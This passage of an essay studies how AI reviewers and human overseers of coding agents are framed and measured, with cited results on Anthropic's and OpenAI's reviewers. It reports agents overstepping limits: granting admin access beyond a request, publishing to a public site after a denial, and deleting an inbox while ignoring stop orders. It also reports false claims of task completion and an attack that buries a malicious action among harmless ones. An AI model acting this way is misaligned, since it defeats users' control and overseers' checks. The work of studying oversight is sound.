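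Safe-first wording made three of the four smaller models lean towards "safe", but the evidence is weak. Only the result for GPT-5.4-mini would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four models, and that model's verdicts changed barely more often than when the researchers reran the same prompt. The test also doesn't fully isolate the effect of framing. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the new order can alter the default in borderline cases, and "must not" is stronger than a description of appropriate behaviour.

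Even with those differences, safe-first wording changed fewer than 10% of verdicts beyond chance, while explicitly changing the default and threshold affected 32–71%. Replacing one of the four smaller models with another changed 12–37% of verdicts under the same policy. A developer worried about a reviewer's strictness would probably learn more by testing another model than by choosing between "guard" and "adjudicator".

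Irrelevant details can also make models stricter. When the researchers added details such as a version number and a review date to the policy, the four smaller models changed 43 verdicts in total, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. Some of those verdicts would have changed on a second run anyway, but chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. A guard's title might have a similar effect by making a prompt look more official, so an experiment on titles would need a comparison prompt that looks equally official but doesn't mention guarding.

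GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable model in the study, changed its verdicts no more often after a harmless rewrite than after a rerun. It barely responded to safe-first wording, but it followed the change from strict to lenient as readily as the other models did. The researchers still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from harmless rewrites of clear cases. Since reruns changed its verdicts at least as often, that label probably reflects its randomness rather than sensitivity to wording. This is only one model, but its results suggest that a title alone might have little effect on a strong reviewer.

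### Telling an AI reviewer where to look

Braz and colleagues found that a few sentences about security made human programmers far better at finding planted flaws, but they didn't count false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a similar change for an AI code auditor, along with the number of false alarms. The auditor read each piece of code eight times, and the system blocked the code if any reading found a serious fault. An added rule told the auditor to look for problems that the visible tests didn't cover.

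With that rule, the auditor blocked 67 of 110 defective pieces of code, up from 33, but it also blocked 36.7% of correct code, up from 16.0%. d′ rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6, while c fell from about 0.8 to almost 0, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from greater strictness.

In a second test, the same rule raised detection by 20.9 percentage points and false alarms by only 8.0, so it may sometimes do more to help reviewers tell bad actions from acceptable ones. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the human experiment, because the extra detections there may also have come with more false alarms.

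Changing the question can't help much if the reviewer lacks the evidence to answer it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asked AI models to detect when an agent had falsely claimed to finish a task. On one set of customer-service tasks, the study tried five models and five prompts, and also gave a model the full task specification. Shown one false claim and one honest record, none of these combinations would have picked the false claim more than 65% of the time (a d′ of about 0.5). A simple classifier based on word frequencies would have picked it 83% of the time (a d′ of about 1.3). When the stakes are high, the study recommends comparing the agent's account with what actually happened, which gives the reviewer better evidence.

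There is also no good evidence that a general warning improves discrimination. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how well models distinguished users who were right to challenge an answer from users who were wrong. In the neutral condition, GPT-6 Luna had a d′ of 0.9 with its normal prompt, 1.2 with a generic warning and 0.6 with a rule about evidence. The confidence intervals overlap, and the model almost never changed its answer with any of the three prompts.

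### Two passes with different instructions

The two-stage reviewer in Claude Code shows how strictness affects a system in real use. The quick first pass is told to lean towards blocking, and the second reconsiders whatever the first blocked. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the error rates.

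| Reviewer and dangerous cases | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions denied | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, real overreach | 6.6% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Both passes, real overreach | 17% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| First pass, synthetic data theft | 1.8% | 8.5% | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| Both passes, synthetic data theft | 5.7% | 0.4% | 4.2 | 0.5 |

If 1% of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second pass would prevent about 800 false refusals and cause about 10 more false approvals. It would be worth using if a false approval is less than about 77 times as bad as a false refusal.

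The rise in d′ suggests that the second pass also improves discrimination, but this depends partly on the usual assumption that impressions of danger vary equally among safe and dangerous actions. Under that assumption, making the first pass lenient enough to deny only 0.4% of harmless actions would have made it miss 41% of real overreach, whereas the two passes together missed 17%. With the slope of 0.6 that Sterchi and colleagues used for airport X-rays, the expected miss rate falls to 23%. In a test with 52 cases, the difference between 23% and 17% is only about three cases, which could easily be due to chance.

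The synthetic cases give firmer evidence. Even with a slope of 0.6, a more lenient first pass would have missed about 9% of them, compared with 5.7% for the full system. With 1,000 cases, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the second pass probably improves discrimination, at least for data theft.

The improvement may come from the second pass's reasoning rather than its different default, and reasoning can also change how readily a reviewer approves. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI judges decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met written criteria. Judges that gave a verdict before explaining it were more likely than judges that explained first to say a criterion had been met, whether or not it had. A fair comparison of defaults would therefore have to keep the amount and order of reasoning the same.

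Zhang and colleagues also changed the judge's default much more cleanly, by adding one instruction to the prompt. It told the judge either to treat ambiguous support as insufficient or to accept reasonable indirect support. But they measured only how often the verdict stayed the same, so the results don't show which instruction made the judges more accurate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had authorised the action. The reviewer had done the part of the job a guard would emphasise but misjudged what the user wanted, which is more the adjudicator's concern. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

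The company also tried hiding the user's messages, so that the reviewer saw only the agent's actions. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested. It made the errors expected of a nearly pure guard, since it could judge the danger but not the user's wishes.

An independent test produced a much worse result for the whole system. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which summarises the study, the test covered 253 actions, and the system let through 81% of those it should have stopped. This was largely because it allowed many file edits without sending them to the reviewer. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the reviewer's judgement or the wording of its prompt.

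Newer models have done better against a different threat. Willison (2026) quotes a test of models from July 2026 in which all 720 attempts to plant harmful instructions failed against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 running with the automatic reviewer. He wanted more independent confirmation. The test also doesn't show whether the reviewer has become better at recognising when a well-meaning agent overreaches.

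### How accurate is Auto-review?

OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, such as weakening security or doing something irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues also report that it denied 99.3% of synthetic cases in which planted instructions led an agent to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data.

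If every action the users approved was safe, the first two figures give a d′ of about 3.7 and a c of about 0.5. These values are close to those for both passes of Anthropic's reviewer on real overreach, but the similarity may be a coincidence. OpenAI's cases were synthetic, and synthetic cases can be easier to recognise than real ones, as they seem to have been in Anthropic's own tests. Users may also have approved some unsafe actions, in which case some of Auto-review's apparent false refusals were correct.

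You can't tell how strict a system is from its name. OpenAI keeps the policy for its AI reviewer in a folder called "guardian", but the reviewer approves nearly everything it receives. The reviewer's stated job is to decide whether a particular action should run, which describes an adjudicator as well as it does a guardian.

Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and recognising what the user wanted. The prompt experiments rarely produced such a difference in ability. Trębacz and colleagues don't report results for the same model under contrasting role descriptions, so we can't tell from Auto-review's accuracy whether its framing helps.

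### Rejecting what nobody has confirmed

AI reviewers can also become stricter when their instructions stay the same. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, every reviewer was told to act as an independent quality-control reviewer and to check claims against the evidence because the assistant was sometimes wrong. Only the assistant's account of its own checking and the labels on the evidence changed.

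Longer accounts lowered the average c from −0.94 to about −1.6, with little change in d′, but the effect varied widely between models. When the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, Qwen3-Next 80B wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Gemma 3 27B's rate rose from 37% to 58%. The rates for two versions of Claude Opus rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically significant.

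The display was part of the problem. Without the labels, the models cited difficulty telling which restaurant a review was about in roughly 60% of their mistaken rejections. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated that complaint and cut the odds of a mistaken rejection by about two thirds. But the three more sensitive models still became stricter as the account grew longer.

With the names in place, about half of the remaining mistaken rejections came from treating something unconfirmed as wrong. For example, a reviewer might reject a restaurant because no review explicitly described the service as good, even though none described it as bad. A guard would also reject when in doubt. The instruction to check claims may have encouraged these rejections, but the models weren't told to reject whatever they couldn't confirm.

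An AI reviewer told only to judge fairly might also act like a guard by default, especially if it receives a long explanation with claims it can't check. Giving it the title of guard might then change little. The Refuse and Answer prompts moved c by about 0.25, while the accounts in this experiment moved it by more than 0.6, but the tasks and models were too different for a precise comparison.

The models still caught nearly all the bad recommendations, but they were always shown the evidence of a mistake. In an approval request, evidence of harm may be missing or hard to find. Anthropic found that its reviewer did worse at catching overreach when it could also read the agent's messages and command results. The effect of an agent's explanation may therefore depend on whether the reviewer can check it.

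### Would people respond in the same way?

When targets become rare, people's thresholds change much more than their ability to find the targets. The prompts in these experiments also mostly changed models' thresholds, so it is reasonable to expect that a person told to guard would deny more requests without becoming much better at choosing which ones to deny.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to people. In the records that Weng and colleagues used, human labels made under strict and lenient standards differed for only about 10% of the full collection. The researchers deliberately included more of these disputed cases in their sample. If we adjust for that, the four smaller models would have changed about 32–69% of their verdicts across the collection. This rough comparison suggests that models respond several times as strongly as people to a stricter standard. However,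 the human annotators didn't work from the same two policies, so their instructions may have differed less than the models' did.

The effect may also fade faster in people. Kentucky's judges gradually drifted away from their new default, but a model is usually given its instructions again with every request. If it reviews each request separately, it has no past decisions to draw on unless a developer includes them in the prompt.

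A role might affect people in ways that these prompts can't reproduce. The forensic experts who leaned towards the side they thought had hired them may have hoped for more work from it. A security officer can expect blame for a breach. Telling a model that it is a guard doesn't give it a career or a manager, so an experiment on models could find that the title has almost no effect even if it has a larger effect on an employee.

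## How should a human check on AI agents be framed?

Without a direct comparison of the two roles, a developer writing a reviewer's instructions can't know which title works better. There is more evidence for telling reviewers what to do when in doubt, which question to answer and where to look. Developers can act on this evidence in five ways, each with a drawback.

### State a default for each kind of action

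A reviewer called a "guardian" still has to guess how much doubt to tolerate unless the developer specifies it. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, 12 of 13 models refused more readily when the prompt included instructions for uncertain cases than when it only named a priority, although the longer prompts differed in other ways too. Since the models became stricter without getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, a default for uncertain cases mostly determines which kind of error a reviewer makes. The right default depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, which varies from one action to another.

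The most important considerations are whether anyone can undo the damage and whether it falls on the user or on other people. Anthropic combines them in a scale for grading harm. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A developer could turn the same two considerations into defaults like these.

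| Kind of action | Example | If in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, affects only the user | Overwriting a scratch file | Approve |
| Easy to undo, affects others | Moving a shared meeting | Approve and tell the user |
| Hard to undo, affects only the user | Permanently deleting the user's notes | Ask the user |
| Hard to undo, affects others | Deleting branches on a shared server | Deny until the user names the target |

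A stricter overseer also refuses fewer safe requests for each dangerous one it stops when it is used only where dangerous requests are more common. If 1% of requests are dangerous, replacing the hypothetical adjudicator with the guard means refusing 99 more safe requests for each extra dangerous one stopped. In a category where 10% are dangerous, the same change means refusing only 9 more safe requests for each.

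The difficulty is that a person or program has to sort the actions. Yan had a model label software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, using only the tools' names and descriptions. On 100 tools it had not seen, the model's main label matched people's 90% of the time, but its full set of labels matched only 69% of the time. In a simulation, "never" rules based on the model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. Yan chose many ambiguous tools for the test, so errors may be rarer in ordinary use.

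A written default also needs something to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Anthropic gives its AI reviewer no discretion over the worst actions. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

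### Screen strictly, then hear the case fairly

A developer can frame the check differently at each stage. A strict first screen can flag anything that might be dangerous, and a second step can weigh each flagged request on its merits. Anthropic's reviewer works roughly this way, and its second pass removed most of the false refusals while letting a few more dangerous actions through.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent proposes a command that deletes branches from a shared server. The first screening step only checks whether the command could destroy something that belongs to other people or that nobody can restore. This command might, so the step flags it before considering what the user meant.

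In the second step, the reviewer checks what the user's words cover and whether anyone still needs the branches, looking for facts both for and against approval. If the user complained earlier about clutter on the server, and all the work on those branches is already in the main version, approval is reasonable. If two of the branches hold unfinished work, the reviewer should deny the command and name those two.

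Whether a person or an AI does the second step affects how much work the person has and which mistakes they can correct. Suppose 1% of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the first screen performs as Anthropic's did on ordinary work and real overreach. It would flag about 935 actions. A person who spent 33 seconds on each, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the fullest display, would need more than eight and a half hours. If an AI reviewed those actions first and the person saw only the ones it still denied, about 120 would remain, which would take a little over an hour. But the person could then correct only false refusals, and would never see the ten or so dangerous actions the AI had wrongly cleared.

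Splitting the work can also weaken responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight-planning template to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become unclear between its two designated overseers. A first reviewer who expects someone else to catch mistakes may screen carelessly. Giving each step its own question and counting its errors separately would at least make such carelessness visible.

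### Record the action and the authorisation first

Before deciding whether to approve an action, a reviewer could write down what it will do and which of the user's words authorise it. For the branches, the reviewer might write "deletes 14 branches from the shared server" and "'clean up old branches', server not mentioned". Seeing the two notes side by side makes the mismatch hard to overlook.

In the misses that Anthropic examined, the AI reviewer's most common error was being too ready to believe that the user had agreed. For example, it might treat the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. A written record may reduce this error but probably won't eliminate it, since the error occurs even though Anthropic's prompt already includes instructions for working out an action's real effect and reading the user's authorisation.

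A survey of 203 developers gives some indirect support for having people check something concrete. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was similar for developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code (61%) and for the rest (67%). But developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Inspecting diffs may have helped them notice risks, or cautious developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

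The record takes time to write, and after many requests a tired reviewer may start pasting in the same sentence. Writing it could also make reviewers stricter in doubtful cases, as Balagopalan and colleagues found when people reported facts instead of judging violations. Software can supply some of the facts. Anthropic now shows its AI reviewer the state of a project's files before any command that could discard unsaved changes. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by adding more context of this kind. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

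The overseer could also use a third line in the record to write what would have to be true for the action to harm someone, since making people consider the opposite case has worked better than telling them to be fair.

### Plant requests with known answers

It is hard to judge reviewers from their ordinary work, because most false approvals go unnoticed. A company can test reviewers by inserting requests whose correct answer it already knows.

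Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers who were using a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer let through, so adding their decisions to the reviewer's would have made almost no difference.

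The testers had no files of their own to lose, and nobody had told them that the study was about spotting danger, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused safe prompts. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which would mean they were poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to refuse. That estimate mixes two groups of people, so a test should also include planted safe requests to measure both refusal rates in the same group.

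The number of planted requests needed depends on the precision required. If a reviewer catches a share p of n dangerous requests, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For a catch rate of 90%, the margin is about 10 percentage points with 35 requests and about 5 with 140. The formula slightly understates the margin for small tests. With a more careful calculation, a reviewer who catches 32 out of 35 could have a true rate from 78% to 97%. Reliably distinguishing a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 80% takes about 200 requests each. At one planted request a day, one reviewer would need seven working weeks to see 35, so a company that wants to compare two sets of instructions will probably have to pool results from many reviewers.

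People also have to agree on which planted requests are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had AI models label 125 agent actions while adopting each of three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious persona called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among all three was only moderate (κ = 0.52). This is some evidence that describing a reviewer differently can greatly change an AI's verdicts, though "cautious" comes much closer than "guard" to telling the model how strict to be.

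Trębacz and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their AI reviewer denied 99.3% of planted-instruction attacks involving outside code, leaked secrets and uploads, but the rate fell to 90.2% when they included other categories such as destructive deletions. The reviewer approved most of the missed actions because it classed them as too minor to deny, and the researchers often agreed.

The safe requests should include some that look alarming. One of Turan's examples is a command that deletes a whole folder of downloaded software packages, which a programmer can download again in minutes. Reviewers should then hear about both their false approvals and their false refusals. Hearing only about false approvals will probably make them stricter, as parole boards may become after a scandal, and hearing only about false refusals will probably make them more lenient. However, planted requests use up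 some of the attention they are meant to measure.

### Make each refusal cheaper

A reviewer can be stricter if a wrongful refusal delays the user only briefly. Suppose a typical false approval destroys 20 hours of colleagues' work and 1% of requests are dangerous. By the cost rule, the hypothetical adjudicator's threshold is best if each false refusal delays the user by about 33 minutes, and the guard's is best if the delay is about four and a half minutes. Shortening the delay can therefore justify a stricter reviewer even if estimates of the damage stay the same.

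One way to shorten it is to give a reason and a safer alternative with each denial. For the branches, the reviewer could reply that the user didn't mention the server, and that the agent may delete local copies or list the server's branches and ask. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The obvious safer alternative was the read-only access the user had requested.

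An explanation can also help an agent get around the refusal. In another incident, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. OpenAI therefore tells its agent not to pursue a denied outcome by indirect means, and interrupts it after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Anthropic hands control back to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. These limits wouldn't stop an agent that got around a denial on its second attempt, so the reviewer has to judge each new attempt by its effect, not just by whether the command looks different.

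### When users go around the reviewer

The main argument against strict guarding is that people stop putting up with it. Trębacz and colleagues describe some users who switch off the sandbox or write very broad permissions, and others who keep the prompts but approve commands they don't understand.

Avoiding review appears to be common, based on Anthropic's figures. In June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered anything run with a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

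If the hypothetical guard's strictness led users to bypass review for a quarter of their work, and that work was as dangerous as the rest, the guard would stop 70% of all dangerous requests instead of 93%. That is about the same as the 69% the adjudicator stops if nobody bypasses it, and users would still face more false refusals in the work the guard did review.

But these users were avoiding frequent questions, not necessarily frequent denials. An AI reviewer can deny an action and let the agent find another route without interrupting anyone, so it can probably be stricter than a person can be before users turn it off. OpenAI also advises companies to reduce requests by giving standing permission for narrow, routine commands, such as running a project's tests, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve large numbers of requests.

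Where harm is irreversible, strict guarding is easier to defend. A company can't take back source code or customer records once they are public. It might reasonably accept hundreds of short delays to prevent one such leak, but it should still work out roughly how many. In Turan's cost table, letting through a catastrophic action is 50 times as bad as stopping a safe one. At a prevalence of 1%, even that ratio justifies a c of only about 0.3 for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, which is closer to the adjudicator's +0.5 than to the guard's −0.5.

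Knowing the stakes are high doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly.

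### How much can one person review?

Turan uses a simulation of reviewer fatigue, with no human reviewers, to argue that sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe. The simulation assumes that a reviewer makes no mistakes until they reach a fixed capacity. After that, their chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. An automatic scorer decides which of the 125 actions go to the reviewer, and the rest run without review.

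| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share sent to the reviewer for the safest result | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the scorer sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones run without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. The best share is in between, but this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and the simulated reviewer never recovers, although a real one could take a break. The percentages are high partly because about two thirds of the actions were dangerous or needed approval, and many were hard to classify, so they don't predict how much danger would get through in ordinary work.

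Anthropic's planted commands partly test the model. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The block rate fell steeply, as it does in the model, but it started far lower. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

An attacker could exploit this kind of fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulates a strict policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has handled 44. If their capacity is 25, they are 19 reviews past it and have roughly a 40% chance of approving the malicious action. Under a policy that sends only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer would have handled 13, which is well within their capacity. With enough harmless actions, the attack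 works against that policy too.

If this is roughly right, every unnecessary request makes the reviewer a little less likely to catch a later dangerous one, so a developer should save reviewers' attention for the decisions where it helps most. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently give them some thought. Asking someone to approve a plan to delete four branches from the server may therefore be a better use of their attention than asking about each command that follows.

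### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for these systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Article 14 may never apply to many coding agents, because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

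The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since telling negotiators about self-serving bias had no effect on them.

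The article gives oversight a purpose closer to a guard's than an adjudicator's, since oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But it doesn't specify how overseers should see their role, how sure they must be before allowing an action, or what they should do when the evidence is inconclusive. It also doesn't require approval before each action. A company could tell its overseers to act as adjudicators or as guards and comply either way.

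The article does make inaction the default for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.
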